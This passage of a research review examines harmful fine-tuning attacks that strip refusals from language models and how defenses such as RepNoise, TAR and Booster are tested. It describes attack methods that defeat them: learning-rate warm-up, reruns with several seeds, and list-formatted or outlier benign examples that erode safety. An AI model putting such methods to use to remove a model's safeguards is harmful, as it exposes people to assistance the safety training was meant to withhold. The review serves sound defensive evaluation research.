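Splitting BeaverTails by category is hard because a question-answer pair can have several labels. Ji and colleagues report a correlation of 0.41 between the categories for discrimination and hate speech. Even the violence label often appears with "non-violent unethical behavior", since the violence category includes incitement and detailed help with crimes. The researcher has to discard any pair with labels on both sides of the split, and rare categories such as animal abuse may have too few examples. Splitting by category also doesn't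 change the style of the answers, which all come from Alpaca-7B.

Taking the attack data from a different dataset also changes its style and usually its topics. The researcher should still check for shared questions, since BeaverTails, PureBad and HH-RLHF all draw on Anthropic's data.

**Choosing settings.** Machine learning researchers usually choose settings using a validation set, which is data kept only for that purpose. *Disentangled Safety Adapters Enable Efficient Guardrails and Flexible Inference-Time Alignment* (2025), a paper on safety filters and related tools, sets aside 10% of the BeaverTails training data for validation and leaves the original test set alone.

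A defense's settings may suit a particular attack, so researchers need to tune it on a separate attack, with different harmful examples, a different benign task and different test prompts from the one used for the reported results. Changing only the test questions is not enough. For example, a researcher could tune a defense on SST2 mixed with BeaverTails, fix the settings, and then report results for dialogue summaries mixed with LAT-Harmful. The older defenses in the comparison should get the same number of tuning runs on the same tuning attack. Otherwise the new defense may do better only because its developers tuned it more carefully.

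**Test prompts and judges.** *TokenBuncher* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defends against reinforcement learning attacks, in which the attacker supplies harmful questions and rewards the model for its most harmful answers. Because of concerns about overfitting, the defense is tested on 400 prompts from HarmBench and 313 from StrongREJECT, two public sets of harmful requests, instead of the BeaverTails test set. The paper keeps the BeaverTails classifier as a judge but adds a second, the general-purpose model Llama-3.1-70B.

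The share of flagged answers depends heavily on the choice of test prompts. After an attack on the undefended Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the classifier flagged 45.0% of its answers to HarmBench and 78.6% of its answers to StrongREJECT.

The two judges can also disagree about whether a defense works at all. In one test on HarmBench, Feng and colleagues attacked Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with and without RepNoise:

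| Judge | No defense | RepNoise |
|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails classifier (% harmful) | 46.75 | 65.00 |
| Llama-3.1-70B (higher is more harmful) | 8.99 | 6.86 |

RepNoise made the model more harmful according to the classifier but less harmful according to Llama. Perhaps the protected model still sounded harmful but gave less useful help. Someone would have to read the answers to find out. This disagreement is an extreme case, but both judges' scores indicate that TokenBuncher works well, which is more convincing than a low harmfulness score from either judge alone.

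Feng and colleagues, however, only partly separate their data. The defender trains on 10,000 unsafe BeaverTails examples, and the attacker uses 4,000 unsafe BeaverTails questions. The attacker's reward model, the classifier by Rosati and colleagues, was also trained on BeaverTails. The attack uses only questions, so the two sets overlap wherever they share a question, even if the answers differ. The attacker's questions come from the smaller BeaverTails release. If the defender's examples do too, and the researchers did not deliberately keep the two sets apart, random sampling would put most of the attacker's questions in the defender's set.

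Researchers keep using the BeaverTails classifier partly because it is free and small enough to run on one graphics processor. In the survey, Huang and colleagues describe GPT-4 as more accurate and more widely accepted but too expensive for many research groups. Feng and colleagues also left the Llama judge out of some experiments because of its cost. A cheaper compromise would be to score every answer with the classifier and a random sample with a stronger judge. Researchers can change the prompts for free, since sets such as HEx-PHI and DirectHarm4 are public.

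### Providers do have public harmful data

Researchers who train a defense on BeaverTails can reply that a real provider would do the same. Huang and colleagues argue this for Booster, noting that suitable data are publicly available and that RepNoise and TAR make the same assumption. It would be odd to forbid a defender from using data that anyone can download.

Attackers can download BeaverTails too, and the Booster test is realistic for those who do. But a careless customer's file contains the customer's own material, and a determined attacker has good reason to avoid well-known datasets. Writing new examples takes little work, since ten were enough to break GPT-3.5 Turbo. The reply therefore justifies the defender's choice of data but not the assumption that the attacker's data will look the same. It also doesn't justify taking the test prompts or the judge from BeaverTails.

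Feng and colleagues add that large developers have the resources to collect more varied data. When the attacker used questions hidden in role-play and invented scenarios, TokenBuncher's harmful score on HarmBench rose from 0.75 to 13.5. Adding 10% of the new attack data to the defender's set and training for another 100 steps lowered the score to 0.5.

This suggests that a provider could respond quickly to an attack it had discovered. But the defender had to see a sample of the attack data first, so the result doesn't show how the defense would handle an unfamiliar attack. If the attacker kept using the examples the defender had received, the test broke the survey's rule about separate examples.

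Broader coverage may at least require little data. If 50 examples from one source are enough for Booster, a provider could collect 50 from each of several sources. To test that defense fairly, a researcher would need attack data from a source the provider had left out.

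## Testing with harmful data from another source

A defense that withstands unseen BeaverTails examples may protect against harmful answers in general, or only against ones that resemble BeaverTails. Attacking it with harmful data from another source tests which is true. Developers who have run this test report results ranging from nearly complete protection to none.

*Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (Rosati, Wehner and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of generalization. In-domain generalization means that a defense resists unseen examples from the domain it was built on, as when the developer and the attacker use different samples of toxic text. Cross-domain generalization means that it also resists examples from a different domain, as when the developer uses toxic text and the attacker uses harmful question-answering.

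Papers draw the boundary between the two differently. In that paper, attacking with a withheld category of BeaverTails counts as a mild cross-domain test. In the RepNoise paper, largely the same researchers call withheld categories in-distribution, because the examples still come from BeaverTails. When a paper reports that a defense works on unseen kinds of harm, readers should therefore check whether the attack data also came from a different source.

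*Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* also proposes a strict standard for success, under which the defended model should be no more harmful after the attack than the original safety-trained model was before it. Under a weaker standard, the defended model only has to be less harmful than an undefended one after the same attack. According to the paper, this isn't enough for an actual defense, although most comparisons with an undefended baseline use it.

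### RepNoise at increasing distances

RepNoise dates from 2024, and newer defenses have surpassed it. It is still a useful case because its developers tested it on harmful data that differed to varying degrees from the data used to build it, and they published the failures.

In the main results of Rosati and colleagues, the attacker trains on the same harmful examples as the defender, which they describe as the best case for a defense. They also tested attacks that used BeaverTails examples the defender had not trained on, attacks that used categories of harm withheld from the defender, and attacks where the defender trained on BeaverTails and the attacker on the toxic text from DecodingTrust, or the reverse. Each cell in this table gives the score of the undefended Llama-2-7b-chat after the attack, followed by the score with RepNoise. The scores run from 0 to 1, and the learning rates are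 3, 6 and 8 × 10⁻⁵.

| Defender's data | Attacker's data | Low learning rate | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | Same examples | 0.47 / 0.08 | 0.73 / 0.10 | 0.74 / 0.11 |
| 5,000 from BeaverTails | 5,000 others from BeaverTails | 0.35 / 0.08 | 0.76 / 0.12 | 0.74 / 0.10 |
| BeaverTails without crime | BeaverTails, crime only | 0.49 / 0.08 | 0.76 / 0.10 | 0.77 / 0.13 |
| BeaverTails without violence | BeaverTails, violence only | 0.52 / 0.09 | 0.75 / 0.09 | 0.74 / 0.14 |
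| DecodingTrust | BeaverTails | 0.47 / 0.05 | 0.73 / 0.43 | 0.74 / 0.64 |
| BeaverTails | DecodingTrust | 0.40 / 0.63 | 0.74 / 0.65 | 0.71 / 0.68 |

Within BeaverTails, RepNoise defends about as well against attacks that use unseen examples or withheld categories as against attacks that use the examples it trained on. It narrowly misses the strict standard, since the model scored 0.05 before any attack, but easily meets the weaker one.

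Some of the low scores may be misleading, because a harmfulness classifier also gives gibberish a low score. With sexual content withheld, RepNoise scored 0.00 at the two higher learning rates, which is lower than before the attack. In another experiment, Rosati and colleagues attacked RepNoise at learning rates of 4 × 10⁻⁵ and 7 × 10⁻⁵ and also got 0.00, but they noted that the model no longer wrote fluent text.

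Attacking with data from a different domain removes most of the protection. The version built on BeaverTails does little against toxic text at the higher learning rates, and at the lowest one it is worse than no defense. The version built on DecodingTrust resists the weakest BeaverTails attack completely but the strongest one only slightly. The DecodingTrust version also trained for four passes instead of one and used different loss weights, so these results don't show that toxic text makes better defense data.

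### A smaller change of source

Toxic text differs greatly from harmful advice, so Rosati and colleagues also tested RepNoise on a dataset much closer to BeaverTails. They attacked it with 100 HEx-PHI questions paired with newly written harmful answers. HEx-PHI differs from BeaverTails in the wording of its questions and in a few categories, such as malware. The attack used a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ and a batch size of 64, and ran for 25 epochs.

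| Defender's data | Attacker's 100 examples | Harmfulness |
|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | BeaverTails | 0.06 |
| BeaverTails | HEx-PHI | 0.74 |
| BeaverTails, then 230 other HEx-PHI examples | HEx-PHI | 0.01 |

After the HEx-PHI attack, a model defended with RepNoise was about as harmful as an undefended model after the strongest BeaverTails attacks. The new data weren't fully independent of the old. The model that wrote the harmful answers had lost its refusals through training on 10,000 BeaverTails examples, so its answers probably resembled those used to train RepNoise, and the main change was in the questions.

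The first row doesn't show that RepNoise blocked the BeaverTails attack, because 100 BeaverTails examples also left an undefended model at 0.06 in a separate experiment of similar length. The HEx-PHI examples may simply make a stronger attack, just as LAT-Harmful did far more damage than Anthropic's red-teaming data. Scores for an undefended model under both attacks would help to settle this, but the experiment doesn't include them.

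The third row is better evidence that the source matters, because the attack stayed the same and only the defender's data changed. But the extra defense training used 15 times RepNoise's usual learning rate, and the score is again lower than an unattacked model's. Rosati and colleagues don't say with this result whether the model still wrote normal text.

The RepNoise paper concludes that the defense works only when the defender's examples come from the same domain as the attacker's. It also says that a real defender is unlikely to have examples that overlap much with the attacker's.

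### What TAR's developers varied

Tamirisa and colleagues tested TAR against many more attacks than most developers use. The main version of TAR is meant to keep a model from giving expert knowledge about biological, chemical and cyber weapons. They measure this knowledge with WMDP, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on which random guessing scores 25%.

The tests included 26 attacks on the biology version and 24 on each of the others. The attacks differed in optimizer, learning rate and schedule, batch size, data, and whether they used LoRA. By default, each lasted 500 steps.

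The data varied less than the number of attacks suggests:

| Data used against the biology version | Attacks | Did TAR train on it? |
|---|---|---|
| Biology text that TAR is supposed to forget | 20 | Yes, other examples or the same source |
| Text that TAR is supposed to retain | 2 | Yes |
| Text to forget, then text to retain | 2 | Yes, in the opposite order |
| Hazardous biology text from another dataset | 2 | No |

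Only two attacks used harmful text from an unseen dataset. The chemical and cyber versions had no such attacks because Tamirisa and colleagues could not find suitable data of the same quality.

After the attacks, the biology version answered 35.2% of the questions correctly on average, compared with 70.5% for the undefended model and 61% to 66% for four other defenses. The team reports that TAR was more robust than earlier methods even with the unseen dataset. TAR was weaker against LoRA and against some learning rates outside the range it had trained on. It also lowered accuracy on harmless subjects from 67.3% to 54.7%.

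An average over so many attacks can hide a complete failure. If 24 attacks left the model at 25% and the two with unseen data restored it to 70.5%, the average would be 28.5%, which looks like near-perfect protection. A test of generalization therefore needs separate results for each dataset.

**The refusal version.** TAR's other version is a more direct test of a change in source, and the results are much less impressive. Tamirisa and colleagues built it with attacks on HH-RLHF and then tested it with five attacks that all used ToxicDPO, a set of 541 conversations in which an assistant complies with harmful instructions. They measured how often jailbreak prompts from HarmBench succeeded:

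| Model | Before fine-tuning (%) | After fine-tuning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, no added defense | 14.7 | 72.5 |
| TAR | 31.4 | 63.9 |
| RepNoise, on Llama-2-7B | 18.8 | 74.5 |

TAR kept an advantage of 8.6 percentage points after the attacks, but before the attacks it was more than twice as vulnerable as the undefended model. Its score on a conversation test also fell from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10. The gain is modest given these drawbacks and falls far short of the strict standard.

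The small gain may not be due to the change of source. None of the five test attacks used HH-RLHF, so it isn't clear that this version would have done any better on familiar data.

### The durability re-test

The best-known challenge to RepNoise and TAR came from a group that overlaps with the one behind the 2023 fine-tuning attacks. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, took the models that the developers had released and attacked them again, mostly with small changes to the original tests. Both defenses often failed, but usually not because of new data:

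| Change to the attack | Defense | Data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled examples, five random seeds | RepNoise | Same | Worst run about as harmful as no defense at the two higher learning rates |
| Shuffled examples, five random seeds | TAR | Same | Best run of each of three attacks recovered over 60% accuracy |
| A standard training library | RepNoise | Same | About as vulnerable as no defense |
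| LoRA | TAR | Same | Most of the accuracy recovered |
| Longer warm-up and a gradually falling learning rate | TAR | Same | Most of the accuracy recovered, consistently |
| 100 examples with no harmful content | RepNoise | New | Many harmful answers returned |
| Biology text that TAR was supposed to retain | TAR | New | Most of the accuracy recovered |

Even the two failures with new data don't test cross-domain generalization in the sense used here, because neither attack contained harmful examples. The new data probably didn't break TAR either, since Qi, Wei and colleagues ran that attack with the longer warm-up and falling learning rate that had already defeated TAR on the original data. Still, if harmless text can bring the knowledge back, TAR must have hidden it rather than removed it.

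The re-test makes RepNoise's in-domain results less convincing too. Rosati and colleagues used one random seed, 42, for their main results, and their code didn't shuffle the attack data. They had already noticed that the seed could change the outcome. With 10,000 examples at the highest learning rate, RepNoise withstood three passes with seed 17 but failed after one pass with seed 7. Each withheld-category score therefore comes from a single run, and scores may vary widely between runs. The undefended model's results also suggest this, since at the same learning rate it scored 0.47 after 1,000 BeaverTails examples but only 0.35 after 5,000.

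Qi, Wei and colleagues also found that 75.3% of the items in RepNoise's test set appeared in the data used for the defense and the attack, although the RepNoise paper describes its test questions as unseen. This overlap could widen the gap between the two models, because the attack teaches the undefended model to answer those questions, while the RepNoise model has already been trained against them.

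The HEx-PHI result is also harder to interpret, because Rosati and colleagues ran that attack with a trainer from the standard library used to defeat RepNoise on BeaverTails data in the re-test. Their BeaverTails control used the same trainer, but with only 100 examples it was too weak to reveal the problem. Some of the damage that looks like a failure to generalize may therefore have come from the trainer. Determining how much would require a BeaverTails attack that uses the same trainer and is strong enough to break an undefended model.

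**Damage outside the defended domain.** Before any attack, the revised TAR model complied with 18.8% of HEx-PHI requests, compared with 4.3% for the original Llama model. Qi, Wei and colleagues suspect that training TAR to withhold weapons knowledge made the model forget some of its general refusal training. Similarly, the version of RepNoise built on BeaverTails became more vulnerable to a weak attack with toxic text. Testing with data from another source can therefore show whether a defense has failed to help or has made the model less safe.

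### How TAR's developers replied

Tamirisa and colleagues accepted part of the criticism and revised their paper. They had found that a training library was overriding their random seeds, so TAR had already trained against every order of examples used in the tests. They had also found harmful biology text in the data that TAR was supposed to retain, and they trained new models without it.

With the seeds fixed, they confirmed that TAR's resistance varies at 1,000 steps but say that it stays consistent at 500 in nearly all their attacks. This claim is narrower than the original paper's claim of resistance for up to 5,000 steps. It amounts to what *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* calls weak resistance, where a defense only has to make an attack take more steps than the attacker can run. The re-test attacked TAR for 1,000 steps, so it doesn't directly refute the narrower claim.

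Some of the failures depended on a lucky seed or a particular learning-rate schedule, but for open-weight models they still count against these methods. An attacker can run the same attack five times and keep the most harmful model, and a warm-up is an ordinary part of fine-tuning.

The objection is stronger for a fine-tuning service, where the provider chooses the trainer, the schedule and whether to use LoRA, so it could avoid the settings known to break its defense. A customer could still upload the same file several times in case one run breaks the defense. But the provider can't choose the customer's data, so changing the data source matters more here than most of the changes in the re-test.

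### Newer defenses

RepNoise and TAR must both prepare the model before fine-tuning, based on the developer's guess about what an attacker will do. Several newer defenses work during fine-tuning, when the provider already has the user's training data, so the 2024 results don't show that every defense fails on unfamiliar data.

The Bayesian Data Scheduler, which gives less weight to uploaded examples that conflict with the provider's safety data, needs no harmful examples of its own. Hu, Shen and colleagues see this as an advantage because developers can't simulate every attack in advance.

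Hu, Shen and colleagues report harmful scores of around 1 against out-of-distribution attacks, far better than RepNoise's result. An undefended model scores about as low after training on clean data in the Booster test. A low score means less, and the advantage over RepNoise is smaller, if the same attack does little harm to an undefended model.

This approach still relies on the provider's safety data. A harmful example in an unfamiliar area might not conflict with any of the safe answers and so would keep its weight. In another version of the defense, a small neural network learns to assign the weights and can then be reused on new data without retraining. This saves computing time, but the network might incorrectly weight harmful examples unlike those it learned from. The version that learns new weights for each file avoids this risk.

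GradShield also examines the user's own examples and reduced attack success with both LAT-Harmful and the red-teaming data. TokenBuncher did less well when attackers hid their questions in role-play, until the defender trained on a sample of the new attack.

Each defense's developers ran their own tests, using different models and measures, so the results can't be ranked. They do suggest that a provider has a better chance against unfamiliar data if the defense can examine that data first. Someone who releases a model's weights can't do this, and doubts about defenses for such models have continued. A May 2026 paper is titled *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*.

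### Why protection might not transfer

An alignment-stage defense might block something that all harmful fine-tuning has in common, such as a shift inside the model from refusing to complying, or it might only make the model slow to learn from one dataset.

A simplified calculation shows how the defense could end up tied to one dataset. Suppose the defender trains on dataset *D*, the attacker on *A*, and the test looks for harmful answers like those in *T*. Let *g*ᴅ, *g*ᴀ and *g*ᴛ be the gradients of the loss on each dataset, meaning the directions in which a change of weights raises that loss fastest. One plain training step of size *η* on the attacker's data changes the loss on the test answers by about

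−*η* (*g*ᴛ · *g*ᴀ).

If the two gradients point in similar directions, the loss falls and the harmful answers become more likely.

Booster penalizes how much a simulated gradient step on *D* reduces the loss on *D*. For a small, plain gradient step of size *α*, this reduction is about *α*‖*g*ᴅ‖², so the penalty pushes the gradient *g*ᴅ toward zero. If the attack and test data come from the same source as *D*, their gradients should shrink too, so the attack should achieve little. The penalty does not directly shrink the gradients of data from other sources. This is only a rough guide, because real attacks take many steps and usually use AdamW.

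Training a model on one kind of harm makes it comply with other kinds too, so different harmful datasets must have something in common. A general defense would have to block that shared part. RepNoise's success with withheld categories suggests that it blocks at least what the BeaverTails categories share, but what they share could be a general tendency to comply or just the style of Alpaca-7B's answers.

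Rosati and colleagues believe that RepNoise removes information about harm from the model's internal representations, which would make its protection fairly general. They tested this with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to distinguish harmful from harmless BeaverTails examples using only those representations. The probe was significantly less accurate on an early version of RepNoise than on the undefended model. With the settings used for the main results, its accuracy was only 0.003 lower on average, a difference that could be due to chance.

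But this later version resists attacks better. If RepNoise worked mainly by removing information, we would expect the later version to resist them less well. Removal is also hard to reconcile with the re-test, in which 100 examples without harmful content brought many harmful answers back.

Some of TAR's success may come from unstable training. Qi, Wei and colleagues found extremely large gradients in the first few steps of an attack, followed by a jump in the loss. They suspect that the resulting updates damage the model before it can relearn anything. With a long learning-rate warm-up, which keeps the early updates small, the attack's loss fell smoothly toward zero. This kind of protection might well work against many datasets but fail when the attacker changes the learning-rate schedule.

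Some evidence suggests that training a defense against one attack can also help against others. Tamirisa and colleagues added a simulated attack to TAR's training that switches between harmful and harmless biology text, because a similar attack had broken earlier versions. Average accuracy after the two test attacks of this type fell from 58.7% to 29.7%. The average over all 26 attacks fell from 44.9% to 35.2%, which implies a drop of about 8 points for the other 24. Most of those 24 used the same biology text, though, so the benefit may have carried over to new settings more than to new data.

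### Evidence that would settle it

In the most informative experiment, a developer would build the same defense from 1,000 BeaverTails examples, from 1,000 examples spread over two sources, and from 1,000 spread over four, then attack each version with a source that none of them had used. Adding sources should improve protection against the unused one if the defense can learn what harmful datasets share, but only against the included ones if it just learns individual datasets. The tests of RepNoise with 230 extra examples and TokenBuncher with extra attack data don't show which is true, because the researchers tested each repair on the kind of data they had just added.

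The attacks also need to be equally strong. A researcher can adjust the number of examples until each dataset raises an undefended model to the same harmful score, say 70, and then use those settings on the defended model. Any remaining difference between datasets would then be much less likely to come from one attack being stronger. Running several seeds and including a run with a long warm-up would help rule out protection that depends on luck or unstable training.

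Tracking the loss during these attacks would show how fast a defended model learns the harmful answers. If it learns from BeaverTails slowly but from LAT-Harmful as fast as an undefended model does, the protection is specific to BeaverTails. If it learns slowly from both, the protection might be general, or the model might just have trouble learning any answers in that format.

Harmless questions with answers in the style of Alpaca-7B would help tell these last two apart. Rosati and colleagues found that a model defended with RepNoise learned harmless tasks about as well as the undefended model. But those tasks involved turning text such as restaurant descriptions into structured data, which looks nothing like BeaverTails. If a model can learn those tasks but not harmless answers in BeaverTails' format, its defense is against the format, and an attacker could get around it by rewriting the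 examples.

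## Testing with purely benign data

Most customers of a fine-tuning service mean no harm, and many of their files probably contain no harmful examples, which makes their harmful ratio *p* 0. Huang and colleagues count this as a special case of harmful fine-tuning because training on ordinary data can also weaken a model's refusals. This case is difficult for defenses because a filter has no harmful examples to find, and a model prepared for harmful examples may not be prepared for benign ones.

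The customer may not notice the damage either. Qi and colleagues imagine someone who fine-tunes a model into a chatbot for high school students, trusts the original safety training, and does not check whether the fine-tuned model is still safe.

### The first results

In their 2023 experiments, Qi and colleagues used Alpaca and Dolly, a set of about 15,000 instructions and answers from employees of the software company Databricks. They first removed 1,902 examples from Alpaca and 387 from Dolly that seemed related to safety, leaving about 50,000 and 14,600. They trained each model for one pass over the data and had GPT-4 grade its answers to the HEx-PHI prompts. They also trained Llama on LLaVA-Instruct, which teaches a language model to answer questions about images. The table gives the percentage of answers with the worst grade.

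| Model | Benign data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5 | 31.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5 | 23.9 |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3 | 16.1 |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6 | 12.1 |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0 | 18.8 |

These increases were much smaller than those from 100 harmful examples, which raised the share to at least 80% in both models. They also varied by category. Malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning seemed more vulnerable than other categories with both models and every dataset. A test set without malware prompts, such as BeaverTails, could therefore understate the damage.

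Training settings made a large difference. When Qi and colleagues raised Llama's learning rate on Alpaca from 2 × 10⁻⁵ to 5 × 10⁻⁵, the share of harmful answers rose from 16.1% to 34.2%. Also reducing the batch size from 128 to 16 brought it to 46.4%. More passes over the data did not increase the share. After five passes, it was 13.0% for Llama and 23.0% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, perhaps because overfitting had also made the models worse at giving harmful answers.

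### Why SST2 seems harmless

In contrast, the papers that mix harmful and benign data report low harmful scores after fine-tuning on benign data alone. In the Booster test with no harmful examples, all five methods, including the undefended baseline, had harmful scores between 0.9 and 1.9 after fine-tuning on SST2. Ham and colleagues measured 2.2 for an undefended model fine-tuned on GSM8K. From these results alone, a provider might conclude that benign fine-tuning is safe.

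The learning rate is part of the explanation. In their survey, Huang and colleagues say they fine-tune on SST2 at 10⁻⁵ partly because this rate teaches the task without raising the harmful score much. A provider would sensibly make the same choice, but the benign condition is then safe partly because the rate was chosen to keep it so. Qi and colleagues also ran Alpaca with LoRA at 10⁻⁴, ten times the SST2 rate, and 25.2% of the answers got the worst grade. The low rate does not protect against harmful data, since 100 harmful examples still raised the harmful score of the undefended baseline in the Booster paper to 33.7.

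The task probably matters too. SST2's uniform format lets the model learn the task without changing how it responds to other prompts. Alpaca and Dolly train it to answer thousands of different requests directly, which is closer to complying with a harmful one. However, *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reports that attack success on Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B rose even after fine-tuning on SST2, GSM8K or code, with no harmful examples in the data.

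Another possible reason is the starting model. The Booster baseline was tested on the same kind of questions it had learned to refuse, and it may have been refusing harmless requests as well. A model that refuses too much can come to refuse less often and still refuse the harmful prompts.

An experiment by Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, helps narrow this down. They also started from Llama-2-7B without safety training, taught it to refuse BeaverTails questions and used the BeaverTails classifier as the judge. However, they mixed the refusals with 52,000 ordinary conversations and tested with HEx-PHI. The harmful score was 3.3 before fine-tuning, 32.3 after Alpaca and 29.7 after dialogue summaries. So neither the homemade safety training nor the classifier is enough to explain the near-zero results. The task, the training settings,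 the amount of data and the test prompts remain possible explanations. Replacing SST2 with Alpaca in the Booster test, and changing nothing else, would be a good way to start separating them.

Results with GSM8K can depend heavily on the setup. He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-chat on 100 random GSM8K problems and gave it 520 AdvBench instructions. On average over five runs, 41.0% of the answers got the worst grade, compared with none before fine-tuning. Ham and colleagues had used ten times as many problems and seen almost no damage.

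| Test | Starting model | Benign data | Harmful answers afterward (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Booster | Llama2-7B, trained on refusals | 1,000 from SST2 | 1.3 |
| Ham and colleagues | Llama3-8B, trained on refusals | 1,000 from GSM8K | 2.2 |
| Qi and colleagues | Llama-2-7b-Chat | About 50,000 from Alpaca | 16.1 |
| Hsiung and colleagues | Llama-2-7B, trained on conversations and refusals | 52,000 from Alpaca | 32.3 |
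| He and colleagues | Llama-2-7b-chat | 100 from GSM8K | 41.0 |

Studies use different measures and test prompts, but results can differ even when those are the same. Qi and colleagues and He and colleagues both trained Llama-2-7b-chat on Alpaca for one pass in batches of 128, then measured the share of its answers to AdvBench instructions that contained no refusal phrases. Qi and colleagues got 5.2%, and He and colleagues got 43.6%. A different learning rate might explain the gap, but a single figure for the effect of Alpaca would still be misleading.

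### Which benign examples do the damage

Fine-tuning on a small part of a benign dataset can do more harm than fine-tuning on all of it. He et al. picked 100 harmless Alpaca examples that the model processed similarly to known harmful ones. After training on these, Llama-2-7b-chat gave answers that received the worst grade on 71.0% of the test prompts. The figure was 13.0% for 100 random Alpaca examples, 34.6% for the full dataset and 65.8% for the 100 harmful examples in PureBad. The same selection also damaged other models. For Llama-3-8B, for instance, the figure was 57.0%, compared with 25.9% for random examples.

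Many of the selected examples turned out to be lists or math problems, so He and colleagues tested those formats directly:

| 100 examples from Alpaca | Worst-graded answers (%) |
|---|---|
| Random | 13.0 |
| Lists | 39.4 |
| Math | 56.3 |
| Random, with the answers rewritten as lists | 55.5 |

The last row is the best evidence that format itself can weaken refusals, because the questions stayed the same and only the form of the answers changed. Hsiung and colleagues also found that fine-tuning on lists makes models much less safe. After 100 list examples, their 7B model had a harmful score of 69.7, compared with 64.0 after PureBad. A 13B model scored lower after the list examples (67.7) than after PureBad (73.3).

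*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists several proposed explanations for why fine-tuning on benign data can weaken a model's safety. One is that refusals depend on the first few words of an answer, and a list opens with "1." instead of an apology. Another is that safety depends on a small share of the weights, and a third is that fine-tuning pulls a model back toward its much larger original training.

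He et al. also checked whether the gradients of benign and harmful data point in similar directions. If they do, benign training should make harmful answers more likely. The cosine similarity, which runs from −1 to 1, was 0.05 for lists, 0.01 for GSM8K and about −0.04 for random examples. The signs fit the theory, and GSM8K also lowered the loss on harmful answers in the survey's experiment. But gradient similarity can't fully explain the damage, because GSM8K did more damage than lists despite a lower similarity, and random examples did some damage despite a negative one.

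A later method, introduced in *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (Guan, Hu and colleagues, 2025), needs no harmful examples for comparison. It looks for outliers, meaning benign examples that are unusual for the model. GPT-4 graded the harmfulness of the fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat from 1 to 5. The average was 1.21 after fine-tuning on 100 random Dolly examples, 1.61 after the full dataset and 3.71 after 100 outliers, slightly above the 3.55 for PureBad.

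A file of 100 outliers would look suspicious, and the model would learn little from it. Guan and colleagues therefore also tested a set of 2,000 Dolly examples in which 1%, or about 20, were outliers. Harmfulness still rose significantly compared with training on a set of random examples. In another experiment, they trained on 100 outliers first and then on 2,000 ordinary examples. Much of the damage remained after the second round, so a provider can't assume that later benign training will restore safety.

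Benign examples with very short answers were also unusually damaging, though the resulting model could give only brief harmful replies. This is hard to reconcile with the SST2 result, since SST2's answers are a single word. The variety of questions may explain the difference. Short answers to many kinds of questions could teach a model to answer anything without a preamble, whereas SST2 teaches it to do so after one particular instruction. The low learning rate in the Booster test may also have hidden an effect from SST2.

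### Similarity to the safety training data

Hsiung and colleagues suspect that damage also depends on how closely the customer's task resembles the data that taught the model to refuse. To test this, they ranked about 7,700 BeaverTails questions with refusals by their similarity to a task. They trained one model on the 5,000 most similar refusals, another on the 5,000 least similar, a third on a random 5,000 and a fourth on all of them. After each model was fine-tuned on the task, these were the harmful scores:

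| Model and task | Most similar | Random | Least similar | All 7,700 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, Alpaca | 44.7 | 41.3 | 39.7 | 32.3 |
| 7B, dialogue summaries | 39.0 | 36.7 | 35.7 | 29.7 |
| 13B, Alpaca | 52.8 | 53.3 | 48.7 | 38.0 |
| 13B, dialogue summaries | 80.3 | 76.3 | 70.0 | 53.3 |

The least similar refusals held up better than the most similar ones in every row, and again when Hsiung and colleagues used only 1,000 refusals. The direction is consistent, but most of the gaps are small enough that any one of them could be due to chance. The random refusals also don't always fall between the two.

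The largest gap in the table is 10.3 points, and part of it also existed before the models were fine-tuned on any task data. At that point, the 13B models with the most similar refusals already had an average harmful score of 16.7, compared with 10.3 for those with the least similar refusals.

The amount of safety data mattered more. Training on all 7,700 refusals beat the best set of 5,000 in every row, by 6 to 17 points. Hsiung and colleagues suggest that a provider could keep several safety-trained models and pick the one whose safety data least resembles the customer's file. On these results, a provider would do better with one model trained on more refusals.

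Similarity to the safety data doesn't explain the differences between tasks well. Hsiung and colleagues chose the two tasks to cover high and low similarity, presumably with Alpaca as the similar one. Yet the summaries damaged the 7B model about as much as Alpaca did, and the 13B model far more.

### Most defenses have faced only part of the problem

In their survey, Huang and colleagues checked which kind of fine-tuning data each defense's own paper used. At least 11 papers tested with only harmful data, at least 10 with only benign data, and at least 10 with both.

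| Data in the defense's own paper | Examples |
|---|---|
| Harmful only | RepNoise, TAR, BackdoorAlign, Constrain-SFT, SAFT |
| Benign only | PTST, SaLoRA, RSN-Tune, SafeInstr, LDIFS |
| Both | Vaccine, Booster, Lisa, Antidote, Safe LoRA |

The original RepNoise and TAR papers therefore don't test what is probably the most common kind of customer, one who uploads only benign data. For PTST, SaLoRA and RSN-Tune, the survey's evidence comes only from benign data. PTST fine-tunes with an ordinary prompt and adds a safety prompt only when the model is in use. SaLoRA keeps the new weights from disturbing the model's existing safety features. RSN-Tune confines safety training to weights that general abilities don't depend on. The evidence is fine-tuning on GSM8K for PTST and RSN-Tune and on Alpaca for SaLoRA, so it doesn't show how the defenses would perform with 100 harmful examples in the file.

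Vaccine, Booster and Lisa are labeled "both" because *p* can be 0 in their tests, but on SST2 the undefended model stays safe at that ratio, so a defense has almost nothing to prevent. The "benign only" label can also mislead, since for LDIFS it refers to image classification, which has nothing to do with refusals.

### Which defenses should carry over

Huang and colleagues instead reason from how each type of defense works. Defenses built on a harmful set should do best against harmful data, since that is what they simulate. Filters should also depend on there being harmful examples to remove. Limits on how far the model moves should help with both benign and harmful data, because training on either shifts the weights. Repairs after fine-tuning assume nothing about the data, so they could also work for both.

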